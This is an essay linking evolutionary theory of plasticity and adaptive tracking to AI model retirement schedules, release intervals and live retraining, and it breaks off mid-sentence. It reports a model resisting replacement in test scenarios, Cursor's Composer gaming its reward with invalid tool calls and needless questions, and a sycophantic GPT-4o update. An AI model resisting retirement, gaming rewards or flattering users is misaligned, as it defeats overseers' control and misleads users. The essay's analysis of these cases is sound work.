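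The experimenters had expected tracking on the slow schedule, and they suggest that the split resembles diversifying bet-hedging. That seems doubtful, because diversifying bet-hedging requires one genotype to produce both types, and here the two types evolved in separate cultures with very little variation within each culture. Their other suggestion, that chance mutations determined which of two about equally successful strategies evolved, fits the evidence better. The plastic populations are also less surprising than they seem, because an alga can respond to temperature directly, and Botero and colleagues' model still produces plasticity at 100 generations per cycle when cues are good.

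The experimenters also cite the by-product explanation. But highly plastic populations grew about as well as the others in steady temperatures, so any disadvantage of plasticity was too small to measure. If there was no disadvantage, the model by Rago and colleagues predicts that all six populations on the slow schedule would eventually become plastic. The eight or so temperature switches may have been too few to test this.

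Predictability may matter separately from the amount and speed of change. To isolate its effect, Vinton, Ibbott and colleagues kept nine populations of fruit flies for 11 generations (*Environmental predictability drives different routes to adaptation*, 2025). Three lived at a constant 27°C. Three went through a fixed daily cycle between 21°C and 33°C, with a new temperature every three hours. The last three had the same temperatures in an order the experimenters reshuffled every Monday.

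They tested some flies straight from these conditions and others after two generations at 27°C, which removed most effects of the parents' surroundings. In the second test, flies from the predictable cycle had evolved longer lives by the tenth generation, and flies from the reshuffled cycle laid about 25% fewer eggs than flies from constant conditions. But the populations did not differ in plasticity in either test, as their survival and egg-laying responded to temperature in much the same way.

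So predictability affected which traits evolved, but it did not have the effect on plasticity that theory predicts. However, the experiment lasted only eleven generations, and the laboratory stock had lived at a constant 25°C for decades. The reshuffled order also repeated every day until the following Monday, so it was partly predictable. Because each fly experienced 112 temperature changes in a two-week generation, the experiment is good evidence about predictability within a lifetime but no evidence about slower change. Vinton and colleagues contrast their result with long-term work on a salt-tolerant alga, in which less predictable conditions did reduce plasticity.

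Flexibility can also survive for a long time without obvious use. *Environmental heterogeneity does not affect levels of phenotypic plasticity in natural populations* compares wild Danish fruit flies with flies that had spent more than 100 generations in a laboratory. The two populations differed in the average value of almost every trait, but their plasticity was similar in every trait except development time. Much of a population's flexibility may therefore remain after a short stable period, at least if it reduces fitness only slightly.

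An experiment described by the National Institute of Genetics (2026) in Japan gives a clearer example of a short-term loss with a later benefit. For 12 weeks, researchers raised the salt content of water containing the freshwater alga *Chlorella vulgaris*, with no, small or large fluctuations along the way. Populations that had experienced large fluctuations grew slowest at the final salt level, but fastest when the researchers raised it further. This is what we would expect from variability selection, though the benefit appeared in more extreme conditions rather than in ones that had returned.

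### Populations that become faster at tracking

Potts answered the timescale puzzle by proposing that the population's capacity to adjust, rather than the individual's, evolves. An individual may remain a specialist while its descendants become quicker to specialise in something else. Biologists call the capacity to produce useful new variants evolvability.

In the model in *Evolution of Genetic Potential* (2005), the outcome depends on how often conditions change. Frequent change produces flexible organisms, and very infrequent change produces genotypes that most mutations hardly affect. In between, evolution favours genotypes that a few mutations can convert from one useful form to another. This middle outcome occurs when conditions change every 10 to one million generations if the mutation rate is 1 in 100,000, but only every 1 to 1,000 generations or so if the rate is 1 in 100. Raising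 the mutation rate therefore has the same effect as lengthening the periods between changes, which agrees with Rago and colleagues. The wide middle range also suggests that cycles of several hundred generations may be more likely to produce lineages that readapt quickly than flexible individuals.

Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, tested this with small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for processing time. Each of two environments rewarded different logical tasks and penalised those rewarded by the other. The environments alternated every 3, 30 or 300 generations on average, for about 30,000 generations. In a separate treatment, the rewards changed at random among 64 possible combinations.

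At the end of the experiment, Kumawat and colleagues took the most common program in each population and made every possible version with one or two mutations, more than three million per program. They counted how many of these suited the opposite environment perfectly. The median was about 45,800 when environments had alternated every 30 generations, 4,600 when they had alternated every 300, 16 after random changes, and 1 in a constant environment. Populations that had alternated every 30 generations also readapted several times as fast after a switch as those that had alternated every 300. Populations can therefore evolve to track change much faster, but in this experiment they did so only when the same conditions kept returning.

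Most studies of this kind use a single pair of environments, which makes it hard to tell a general effect of change from a peculiarity of that pair. *The variability of evolvability* (Petak, Frati and colleagues, 2025) used 105 pairs. Each digital organism was a row of 22 cells with a network of genes that switched one another on and off as the organism developed. Its fitness depended on how closely the resulting pattern of gene activity matched a target. Populations of 1,000 evolved for 10,000 generations, and the target switched every 300. The cells' starting state changed with the target, which gave the organisms a cue they could evolve to use.

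Populations in changing environments reached a higher best fitness than those that evolved under either target alone for some pairs of targets, and a lower one for others. Change much more consistently raised the average fitness of populations and made organisms less sensitive to mutations. Petak and colleagues suggest that changing targets prevent populations from settling on narrow fitness peaks, where a single mutation can do great harm.

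They then examined 15 of the pairs to find out why the effect on best fitness varied. The population's position just before a switch helped explain it, whereas the number of active cells in the targets, the overlap between targets and their difficulty did not. In one pair, many mutations of the best organism improved its match to the upcoming target, so the population could adapt quickly. In another, almost no mutations affected that match, and evolving under the first target had left the population in a worse position than a random start. Across 13 of the pairs, the spread of these mutational effects explained about half of the variation in whether change helped. Adapting to one set of conditions can therefore make it easier or harder for a population to adapt to the next.

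Plasticity evolved consistently in only two of the 15 pairs. In those two, some organisms also produced the right pattern from starting states they had never met, so they had captured the rule behind the targets rather than just memorising two patterns. In two other pairs, organisms remained specialists, but a growing share of their offspring did better than the parent after each switch. Petak and colleagues found no lasting mixture of types left over from previous environments, so selection among surviving lineages is unlikely to explain either outcome.

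Their selection rule was severe, since only the best 100 of 1,000 organisms reproduced, and they note that a different rule might change the results. In a University of Vermont account of the work, Petak presents such models as a source of hypotheses about real populations. Outcomes varied, so it is unsafe to infer flexibility just because conditions kept changing.

### Requirements for a claimed case

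Any claim that slow, repeated change has produced flexibility should meet four requirements:

- **Recurrence.** Conditions must return, or new conditions must follow the same rule as old ones. If organisms rely on a cue, it must also keep its meaning. In the model by Rago and colleagues the best trait value always depends on the cue in the same way, and random changes did little for evolvability in the experiment by Kumawat and colleagues.
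- **Enough generations.** A population has to go through many swings, with enough generations for selection to act on each. Algae became more plastic over 300 to 400 generations, whereas simulated populations often needed thousands.
- **Surviving variation.** When conditions change, something must remain for selection to build on. It may be a minority of plastic individuals, partial plasticity throughout the population, or specialists that a few mutations can convert. New mutations must also continue to arise.
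- **An affordable cost.** Flexibility must not be so costly that it disappears between swings. According to the formula in *The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis*, if mutations destroy plasticity at a rate of 1 in 10,000 per generation, reducing its disadvantage from 1% to 0.1% makes it last about eight times as long. Removing the disadvantage altogether makes it last another six times as long, after which mutation alone sets the limit.

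## How long AI models stay in service and how often successors arrive

To count how many generations of AI models pass during each swing in deployment conditions, we need to know how long a generation lasts. We could measure it by service life, the time from a model's release to its retirement, or by release interval, the time from a model's release to that of its successor in the same product line. Providers publish enough dates to calculate both. At Anthropic and OpenAI, models released in 2025 mostly have service lives of 12 to 21 months, while successors in the main product lines arrive about every two months.

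### Service lives

The dates here apply to each company's API, the interface through which other companies' software uses its models. Anthropic's *Model deprecations* lists retirement dates for the Claude models, which come in several lines, including the large Opus, the mid-sized Sonnet and the small Haiku. The list has no release dates, but the names of older models contain a date. Opus 4.1, for instance, is named claude-opus-4-1-20250805, and Anthropic retired it on 5 August 2026, 365 days after that date.

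OpenAI's *Deprecations* and a later table from OpenAI allow the same calculation for most GPT models. Google's *Gemini deprecations* gives release dates directly. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements, lists the most recent shutdowns.

| Model | Start | End | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | 29 Feb 2024 | 5 Jan 2026 | 22 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19 Feb 2025 | 19 Feb 2026 | 12 |
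| Claude Opus 4 | 14 May 2025 | 15 Jun 2026 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 Aug 2025 | 5 Aug 2026 | 12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 Sep 2025 | 30 Nov 2026 | 14 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1 Nov 2025 | 22 Jan 2027 (planned) | 15 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 13 Jun 2023 | 23 Oct 2026 | 40 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 27 Feb 2025 | 14 Jul 2025 | Under 5 |
| o3 | 16 Apr 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (planned) | 20 |
| GPT-5 | 7 Aug 2025 | 11 Dec 2026 (planned) | 16 |
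| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5 Feb 2025 | 1 Jun 2026 | 16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 Jun 2025 | 1 Dec 2026 | 17 |
| Gemini 3 Pro preview | 18 Nov 2025 | 9 Mar 2026 | Under 4 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | Under 5 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 8 Oct 2026 | Under 2 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 Oct 2026 | 15 Dec 2026 (planned) | 2 |

The date in a model's name can be earlier than its release date. Opus 3's name contains 29 February 2024, but Anthropic released the model in March, according to its *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. Some of the Claude figures are therefore a few days or weeks too high.

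Service lives seem to be getting shorter. OpenAI kept the 2023 version of GPT-4 in service for more than three years, and Anthropic kept the small Haiku 3 for 25 months. The 2026 rows exaggerate this trend because a model released in 2026 can appear among the retired models only if it was retired quickly. Anthropic lists tentative retirement dates of "not sooner than" some day in 2027 for its active 2026 models, which suggests it still intends to keep each of them for at least a year. Haiku 4.5 was still in service at the beginning of December 2026, seven weeks after its earliest retirement date.

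Google's recent practice looks like a real departure. In October 2026 Google withdrew Gemini 3.7 Flash from its developer API after 56 days and began sending all requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. It plans to do the same with Gemini 4 Argon after 63 days, although it described Argon at release as its most capable model. Requests for a retired Claude model, by contrast, fail. But in mid-November, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed 3.7 Flash among the models available to business customers. The 56 days therefore cover only the model's time on the developer API, and its full service life is longer.

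### Release intervals

Anthropic's newest models have no date in their names, so the 2026 release dates here are inferred from the "not sooner than" column. If each date in that column is exactly a year after release, Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, Opus 4.7 on 16 April, Opus 4.8 on 28 May, Opus 5 on 24 July and Opus 5.5 on 22 September. The gaps between releases are 70, 42, 57 and 60 days.

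The one-year assumption fits two models from other lines. Claude Fable 5.2 became available on Google Cloud on 9 November 2026, exactly a year before its earliest retirement date. The assumption also puts the release of Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026, the day Anthropic deprecated its predecessor, Mythos Preview. Neither date comes from an Opus announcement, so individual Opus dates could still be slightly wrong.

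The OpenAI intervals come from version dates in a June 2026 schedule by Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service. They exclude GPT-5.3, which the schedule lists only in specialised chat and coding versions.

| Line | Gaps between releases (days) | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 to 5.5 | 70, 42, 57, 60 | 57 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 5.5 | 133, 90 | 112 |
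| Claude Haiku 4.5 to 5.5 | 357 | 357 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.5 | 98, 28, 84, 50 | 65 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash to 3.8 Flash | 63, 23, 20 | 35 |

A company's release intervals can differ widely between its model lines. TNW (2026), a technology news site, observed in September that Google had released three Flash models in six weeks but had not updated its Pro line since early in the year. Anthropic replaced its largest models about every two months but took almost a year to replace Haiku 4.5. A single figure for the generation length of AI models would hide most of this variation.

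### Why the two measures differ about sixfold

A service life of 365 days is 6.4 times the average interval of 57 days between Opus releases. Service lives are longer than release intervals because Anthropic does not retire a model when its successor arrives, so generations overlap. If both stay steady, this ratio is also the number of models from one line in service at any time. At the beginning of December 2026, six Opus models were in service, from 4.5 to 5.5. For Sonnet the ratio is 3.3, and three models were in service.

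Biologists similarly distinguish lifespan from generation length, which is roughly the average age at which parents have offspring. A person may live for 80 years, or roughly three generations. By that definition, an Opus generation lasts about two months if each model counts as the parent of the next. The models share a name, but one may not descend from another, because a provider can train a successor from scratch.

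Service life and release interval coincide in the model by Botero and colleagues, but they matter for different reasons in deployed AI. Service life is the relevant quantity for plasticity because it determines how much change a single set of weights has to cope with. Adaptive tracking depends on the release interval, which determines how quickly a line of models can follow changing conditions through new releases.

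Suppose deployment conditions went through a full cycle every year. R, the number of generations per cycle, would be about 1 if a generation is a model's service life and about 6 if it is the interval between releases. Each Opus model would have to work in every phase of the cycle, but Anthropic could also release new models adjusted to each phase. In the biological simulations, a population rarely has both options at the same cycle length. An AI provider may routinely have both, which would weaken the case that a fluctuating environment forces it towards flexible models.

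### Notice periods and staggered shutdowns

Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. It used to give some models much longer, including 189 days for Opus 3 and 114 for Sonnet 3.7, but every notice it issued in 2026 was 60 to 62 days. That is about the time between one Opus release and the next. Anthropic recommends replacing Opus 4.1 with Opus 4.8, but by the inferred dates, Opus 5 came out 12 days before Opus 4.1 shut down.

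OpenAI's policy is to give at least six months' notice before retiring generally available models and at least three months for specialised variants, while previews may get as little as two weeks. The policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons. OpenAI gave exactly six months' notice for GPT-5, but in October 2026 it gave only three months for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, although both seem to count as generally available.

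Google publishes "earliest possible" shutdown dates for its models and promises advance notice before the actual shutdown. These dates are not very reliable as forecasts. In June 2026, Google's table gave 16 October as the earliest date for Gemini 2.5 Pro. On 18 September, Google announced that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would remain available until further notice. It deprecated 2.5 Pro on 2 November and began sending requests to a newer model on 1 December.

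Models usually leave chat products much earlier than they leave the API. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model*, OpenAI removed GPT-5, GPT-4o and several other models from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but didn't change the API at the time. GPT-5 lasted about six months in ChatGPT, compared with 16 months in the API. Four days later, OpenAI removed from the API a version of GPT-4o based on the one in ChatGPT, but two other versions are due to stay until 14 January 2027, eleven months after most ChatGPT users lost access.

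Companies that offer other developers' models set their own retirement dates. GitHub planned to drop Gemini 2.5 Pro from its coding assistant, Copilot, on 31 July 2026, four months before Google's own change (*Upcoming deprecation of Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash*, 2026). Microsoft planned to keep GPT-5 until February 2027, eight weeks longer than OpenAI, but to retire o3 eight weeks earlier than OpenAI. It also planned to retire GPT-5.2 five months before the older GPT-5.1, so models do not always leave service in the order they entered it.

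A person using ChatGPT may see several generations of models pass while a company using the API keeps the same one. The conditions also differ, because a chat product serves anyone, while a company can restrict its model to a few tasks. An estimate of R should therefore take the service life and the conditions from the same setting.

### What retirement selects on

Anthropic says it retires models to free capacity for new releases. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* explains that the cost and complexity of keeping models available grow roughly in proportion to their number. OpenAI cited declining usage for one group of retirements in 2025, and in 2026 it cited reliability and making it easier to choose a model. When OpenAI announced GPT-4o's removal from ChatGPT, only about 0.1% of users still chose it each day. Google restricted its 2.5 models to existing users in September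 2026 to preserve capacity, six weeks before it deprecated two of them.

Retirement would act like natural selection only if some models lasted longer or left more successors because of their traits. Age seems to explain most of Anthropic's retirements. The Claude models from 2025 that it has retired or scheduled for retirement differ in size and ability, but all have service lives of 12 to 15 months, so their retirement does not favour any type.

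Retirement because of low use is more selective, since it depends partly on whether people prefer a model to the alternatives. A flexible model might keep its users for longer and so stay in service longer. But if a provider guarantees each model about a year and then retires it within a few months, flexibility can extend its service only slightly. Use also falls partly because the provider releases newer models and steers customers towards them.

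The provider also chooses the successor. Google now sends requests for Gemini 2.5 Pro to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which belongs to a different line. When a type disappears from a natural population, it leaves room for whichever surviving type reproduces fastest. Here Google chose the replacement, and it could do so regardless of which other models users preferred.

A few models do seem to have stayed available longer because of their traits. OpenAI restored GPT-4o to ChatGPT after an earlier withdrawal, partly because some paying users preferred its warmer conversational style. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports a critic's view that the campaign to save the model was itself a sign of danger, because it pleased people so well that they resisted its retirement. Anthropic kept Opus 3 available after its official retirement because many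 users and researchers found its character compelling. In both cases the trait that helped was personality, and there is no sign that adaptability played a part.

A model might also try to prevent its own retirement. Anthropic reports that in fictional test scenarios, Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when faced with replacement, and behaved in concerning ways when it had no ethical means to do so. If such behaviour ever delayed a real retirement, retirement would start to favour models that resist it. This would be fairly literal selection, though for a trait no provider wants.

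### Retired and open-weight models

Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models, including retired ones, for at least as long as the company exists, and it hopes to make past models publicly available again. Although Anthropic has retired Opus 3 as a standard product, paying users of its chat product can still use the model, and others can request access through the API.

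A retired Claude model is more like a dormant seed than an extinct species, because its weights are preserved and Anthropic could bring it back even if it had no users. In principle, this removes the danger that a flexible type dies out before conditions change. But Anthropic would have to decide to bring the model back, and it has not promised every model the treatment it gave Opus 3.

OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned models on the same schedule as the models they are based on, so a customer who has adapted a model to a particular task must adapt another one. Microsoft planned to keep fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 running for a year after retiring the original. Fine-tuned models are among the most specialised in use, so retirement may remove some that have no equivalent in the next generation.

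Open-weight models can stay in service indefinitely, because their developers have published the weights for anyone to download and no provider can retire them. Tom's Guide points out that copies of models such as Meta's Llama remain on public sites, and that people fine-tune them into thousands of variants or shrink them to run on a laptop.

Cloud companies nevertheless stop offering open-weight models at about the same age as closed ones. In its June 2026 schedule, Microsoft planned to drop the largest Llama 3.1 model about 23 months after its July 2024 release. It planned to drop DeepSeek-V3-0324, released in March 2025, after about 16 months, and its successor, V3.1, after about 11. Customers can keep using these models by moving to another host or running their own copies.

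These dates measure how long Microsoft offers the models, but people may use their own copies for much longer. Reliable figures on this use are hard to get because a copy on a private server leaves no public record. If many old copies remain in use, they would be the closest equivalent to the surviving minority that variability selection needs, because they could spread again without any provider's permission when conditions changed.

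## How models are updated while in service

A model's behaviour can change while its name stays the same. Between release and retirement, a provider can retrain the weights, edit the instructions that accompany every request, or store notes about a user. The model also adjusts within each conversation. These changes take anywhere from seconds to months.

| Kind of update | What changes | Time per round | Does it pass to later versions? |
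|---|---|---|---|
| New version under an existing name | Weights | About ten weeks for GPT-4o | Perhaps only the training method |
| Online reinforcement learning | Weights | 1.5 to 5 hours at Cursor | To the next checkpoint, but apparently not to the next release |
| System prompt and tool settings | Text and settings sent with every request | Hours | If the provider keeps them |
| Stored memory | Notes about one user | From one conversation to the next | If the provider keeps them |
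| Adjustment within a conversation | The text the model is working from | Seconds or minutes | Only if something saves it |

Prompts, stored memory and conversation leave the weights unchanged, so they depend on plasticity that training has already created.

### New versions under an existing name

GPT-4o entered ChatGPT in May 2024. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI released five major updates to it over the next year, all focused on personality and helpfulness. That is about one update every ten weeks, no faster than OpenAI and Anthropic now release models with new names.

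Each update involves new post-training, the stage that turns a base model, trained on large amounts of text, into an assistant. OpenAI first fine-tunes the base model on good responses. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Staff test many small changes to the procedure separately and combine them into one candidate. Because post-training starts from a base model, a new version may reuse the previous version's training method but not its weights.

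### Online reinforcement learning at Cursor

Cursor, a code editor, has a much faster method. Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026) reports that SpaceX acquired the company in August 2026 and has since renamed the product Grok Build. Before the sale, Cursor trained two of its models on users' reactions. Tab predicts a programmer's next edit, and Composer is an agent that carries out larger tasks.

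Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and users either accept or reject each suggestion it shows. Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, gives a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

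A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance gets an average reward of 0.15, while one with a 10% chance gets -0.15. Training for a higher reward therefore teaches the model to show no suggestion when the chance is below 25%, although nobody programs it to estimate that chance.

The training method, a policy gradient, makes each action more or less likely according to the reward that followed it. The calculation works only with actions that the current version of the model chose, so Cursor has to deploy each new checkpoint to users before it can calculate the next update. In September 2025 each round took 1.5 to 2 hours, which allows 12 to 16 rounds a day.

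The resulting Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. If users typed as much as before, they accepted about as many suggestions (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and rejected at least 21% fewer. Most of the gain in acceptance rate therefore seems to have come from withholding unwanted suggestions.

Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar process for Composer in March 2026:

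1. Cursor serves the current checkpoint to users and collects billions of tokens, or pieces of text, from their sessions.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Cursor calculates from these rewards how to adjust all the model's weights.
4. The new checkpoint goes through a set of tests, including tasks from the company's own coding sessions. If it is not significantly worse on any of them, Cursor deploys it and the next round begins.

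One round takes about five hours. Composer 1.5 showed modest gains in A/B tests, which give different versions to different users at the same time. Its edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response times fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues do not report how many rounds this took, so the gain per round is unknown.

Federico Cassano, who led the research on Composer 2, gave a later but vaguer figure in Sequoia Capital's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, an interview from shortly after that model's launch. He said Cursor shipped a new version every few hours and was trying to shorten the interval, but would eventually have to lengthen it because models were taking on longer tasks. In March, users typically reacted to a suggested edit within an hour. If a task runs for half a day, its reward takes at least that long to arrive,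 however fast the company's computers are.

Cassano also explained why live training can't replace simulation. Users will not give feedback on a model too poor to use, so live training can only improve one that is already good. A simulation can run the same task many times and compare the results, whereas a live user gives the model only one attempt.

Within one release of Composer, each checkpoint starts from the weights of the last and so keeps what the model learned from live training, but the next release apparently does not start from the weights that users helped to shape. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that began as Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, and was then trained on code and simulated sessions. According to Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5*, the next model started from the same Kimi checkpoint, though Cursor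 could still reuse its data, tests and reward rules. In July 2026, Engadget's *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (2026) quoted Cursor as calling Grok 4.5 its most powerful model. Cursor trained Grok 4.5 with SpaceX's AI business.

### When the reward is wrong

Live training adapts a model to whatever the reward measures, which may differ from what users want. One of the two ways Composer exploited its reward involved invalid tool calls, such as a malformed command to read a file. Cursor originally discarded examples containing these calls, so Composer learned to make them on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided a negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures.

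In the other case, part of the reward depended on the code edits Composer made, and it could not be penalized for code it didn't write. The model learned to ask needless clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Its editing rate dropped until Cursor noticed and adjusted the reward.

Jackson and colleagues argue that a model that games its score is more likely to be caught in live use than in a simulation. A simulated test records a higher score, whereas real users are trying to get work done and will object. This argument is convincing for exploits that annoy users immediately, such as broken tool calls and pointless questions, but much less convincing when users like the result.

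In April 2025, for example, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, beginning the rollout on 24 April and finishing it the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT. In an early assessment, the company said that this and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

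OpenAI's pre-release tests had mostly looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. By Sunday the company could see the problem, and late that night it edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

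OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the sycophantic update to too much focus on short-term feedback, and reports that about 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time. Faster rounds of training on the same ratings would probably have made the model more sycophantic, because users' immediate reactions were part of the problem. The company could undo the change quickly only because it had kept the old weights, an option that a natural population lacks when it adapts in an unfortunate direction.

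### Prompts, memory and conversations

OpenAI's emergency edit to the system prompt took effect faster than the full rollback because it didn't require changing the model's weights. A provider or customer can also reuse a prompt when one model replaces another, although the new model may respond to it differently. OpenAI scheduled its service for storing reusable prompts to close on 30 November 2026 and advised customers to move the text into their own software.

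Training can also make the effect of a temporary instruction last. For Composer 2.5, Cursor looked for specific mistakes in long sessions, such as trying to use a tool that did not exist. It inserted a hint at that point, such as a list of the available tools, and recorded how the hint changed the model's probabilities for what to write next. It then trained the model to produce similar probabilities without the hint. This resembles genetic assimilation in biology, in which a trait that first appears as a response to the environment later becomes inherited.

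Stored memory lets a chat product save details about an individual user and supply them in that user's later conversations, so the effect can appear as soon as the next conversation. These details are separate from the model's weights, so a provider can pass them to a new model. But OpenAI found that memory sometimes worsened the effects of sycophancy, though the company had no evidence that it did so broadly.

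Models adjust fastest within a single conversation, where each reply takes account of the text so far. This adjustment normally ends with the conversation, and is limited by how much text the model can take in at once. Composer 2 can handle 200,000 tokens at a time, but Cassano said that it can work through millions by summarising its progress and continuing from the summary. During training, the reward for the finished task also applies to these summaries, so the model learns to include the information it needs to continue. Slower updates to the weights can therefore improve how well a model adjusts within a conversation.

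### Are customers fine-tuning less?

OpenAI is closing its self-serve fine-tuning service in three stages. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never used the service. On 2 July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. On 6 January 2027 it will stop accepting new jobs from the remaining customers. Their existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are based on, so the number of such models can only fall after that date.

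The announcement gives no reason for the closure and no usage figures, so it does not show that customers had lost interest. Some may move to open-weight models, much as Cursor did when it trained its own models from Kimi K2.5 after mainly offering other companies' models. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which supplied infrastructure for that training, told Sequoia Capital that his company helps many customers fine-tune models with reinforcement learning. Fireworks profits from this work, so his account is weak evidence about the wider market. Fine-tuning as a whole may not be becoming rarer, even though OpenAI's customers are clearly doing less of it.

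The evidence that providers are updating their own models faster is also weak. Jain presents Cursor as unusual and notes that most other providers change their models only through named releases every few months. The figures for Tab and Composer are for different products, so they do not show a trend. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI committed to blocking launches over problems such as unreliability or poor personality, and planned an extra opt-in testing phase for some updates. These measures would tend to lengthen each round.

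### How much past data to use

Any provider that updates a model on data from recent use has to decide how much weight to give older data. Old data may describe conditions that no longer hold, but a model that relies only on the newest data will react to noise. In *Constructing stability*, Lee, Flack and Krakauer (2024) calculated the best compromise for a simple learning organism.

The environment in their model has two states, such as more food on the left or more on the right. It switches at random, with probability 1/τE per time step, so each state lasts τE steps on average. The organism can't observe the state directly. At each step it takes a noisy measurement and updates its estimate:

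new estimate = (1 − β) × new measurement + β × old estimate

The number β, between 0 and 1, sets how slowly old information fades. The length of memory, τm, is −1/ln β, which is about 9.5 steps for β = 0.9 and about 100 for β = 0.99.

After a switch, the organism's estimate is poor for roughly τm steps. Lee and colleagues treat the cost during this period as proportional to τm and multiply it by the fraction of time the period takes up, τm/τE. For the rest of the time, a longer memory averages out more noise, a benefit that grows with the logarithm of τm. When memory is much shorter than the conditions last, the quantity to minimise is approximately:

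C × τm²/τE − G × ln τm

C and G are constants. Setting the derivative with respect to τm to zero gives τm = √(G × τE/2C), so the best memory length grows as the square root of how long conditions last. If conditions last 100 times as long, the best memory length is 10 times as long. The remaining mismatch halves when conditions last four times as long. Numerical calculations agree with this rule when conditions change slowly.

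The result depends on several assumptions:

- Switches come at random and at a steady average rate.
- Measurement errors are random, so averaging reduces them.
- Memory fades over a definite period that is much shorter than the time conditions last.
- Being out of date has a cost that grows with the length of memory.

The rule does not depend on this particular updating formula. Lee and colleagues extend it to environments with more than two states and to organisms that speed up or slow down the changes around them. The second extension matters for AI because a popular model may change its users' habits.

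Suppose a provider finds that a week of user data works best when preferences last about two months. If preferences began to last eight months, four times as long, the rule would suggest only doubling the data to two weeks. The rule doesn't determine the original week, which depends on how noisy the data are and how much harm mistakes would do. A service with 400 million requests a day can measure its users' behaviour precisely within hours, whereas a small company fine-tuning on a few hundred examples would have to average over a longer period.

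Cursor's policy gradient method needs data from the current checkpoint, so the company cannot simply train on older data. But the weights still carry the effects of earlier rounds, and the size of each adjustment largely determines how quickly newer rounds override them. The Santa Fe Institute, where all three researchers behind the model have worked, describes the result as a rule that the learning rate should rise with the square root of the rate of change. That rule could guide the size of each adjustment, but only approximately, because a neural network may forget some behaviour much faster than other behaviour.

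The rule also does not protect against biased feedback. If people consistently give higher ratings to flattery, a year of ratings will contain the same bias as a week of them. The organism in the model has a single fading estimate, so it must relearn a state each time that state returns, but a provider can restore an old checkpoint or train a model that behaves suitably in both states.

### Updating one model and selecting among rivals

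If each five-hour round of updating Composer counted as a generation, R would be about 1,750 for a cycle of change lasting a year. In the model by Botero and colleagues, change that slow relative to a generation leads to adaptive tracking when cues are poor. Live training could similarly make Composer more cautious when users start to prefer caution and bolder when they change their minds, so no single checkpoint would need to suit both preferences.

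In each round, Cursor produces one new checkpoint from the previous one and either deploys it or does not, so it is not selecting from a varied population. It uses users' reactions to calculate how the model should change, rather than relying on differences in reproductive success. A single lineage can therefore track changing conditions without competition between flexible and specialised types.

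Updating a single lineage may still produce flexibility. In simulations by Rago and colleagues, plasticity evolved even when only one genotype existed at a time, provided conditions changed before the lineage had fully adapted to them. Users also want different things at the same moment, so the feedback from any five-hour round rewards a model that can tell from context whether to be cautious or bold. This would be true even if conditions never changed over time.

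Fast updating could also weaken selection for flexibility among rival models. When conditions change, a flexible model has an advantage over a specialised one only until the specialised model's provider retrains it. If retraining takes a few days, the flexible model has only those days to attract its rival's users.

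## How fast use moves from one model to another

The faster users move between models, the more of them a flexible model can win before its rivals catch up. The selection coefficient, s, measures that speed as the difference between two competitors' growth rates. Between Anthropic and OpenAI, s was about 1.4 per year in the year to the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, a company would need more than three years to grow from 1% of the two companies' combined revenue to half.

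### The share equation

Suppose that use of model A grows at rate a and use of model B at rate b, and let q be A's share of their combined use. The odds, q/(1 − q), then grow exponentially at the rate s = a − b, and the share changes at the rate

dq/dt = s · q(1 − q)

The product q(1 − q) is largest when the two models have equal shares, so the growing model gains share slowly at first, fastest around 50%, and slowly again near 100%. With s = 0.1 a week, a model with 1% of use gains about 0.1 percentage points a week, while one with 50% gains 2.5.

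The time a share takes to rise from q₁ to q₂ is

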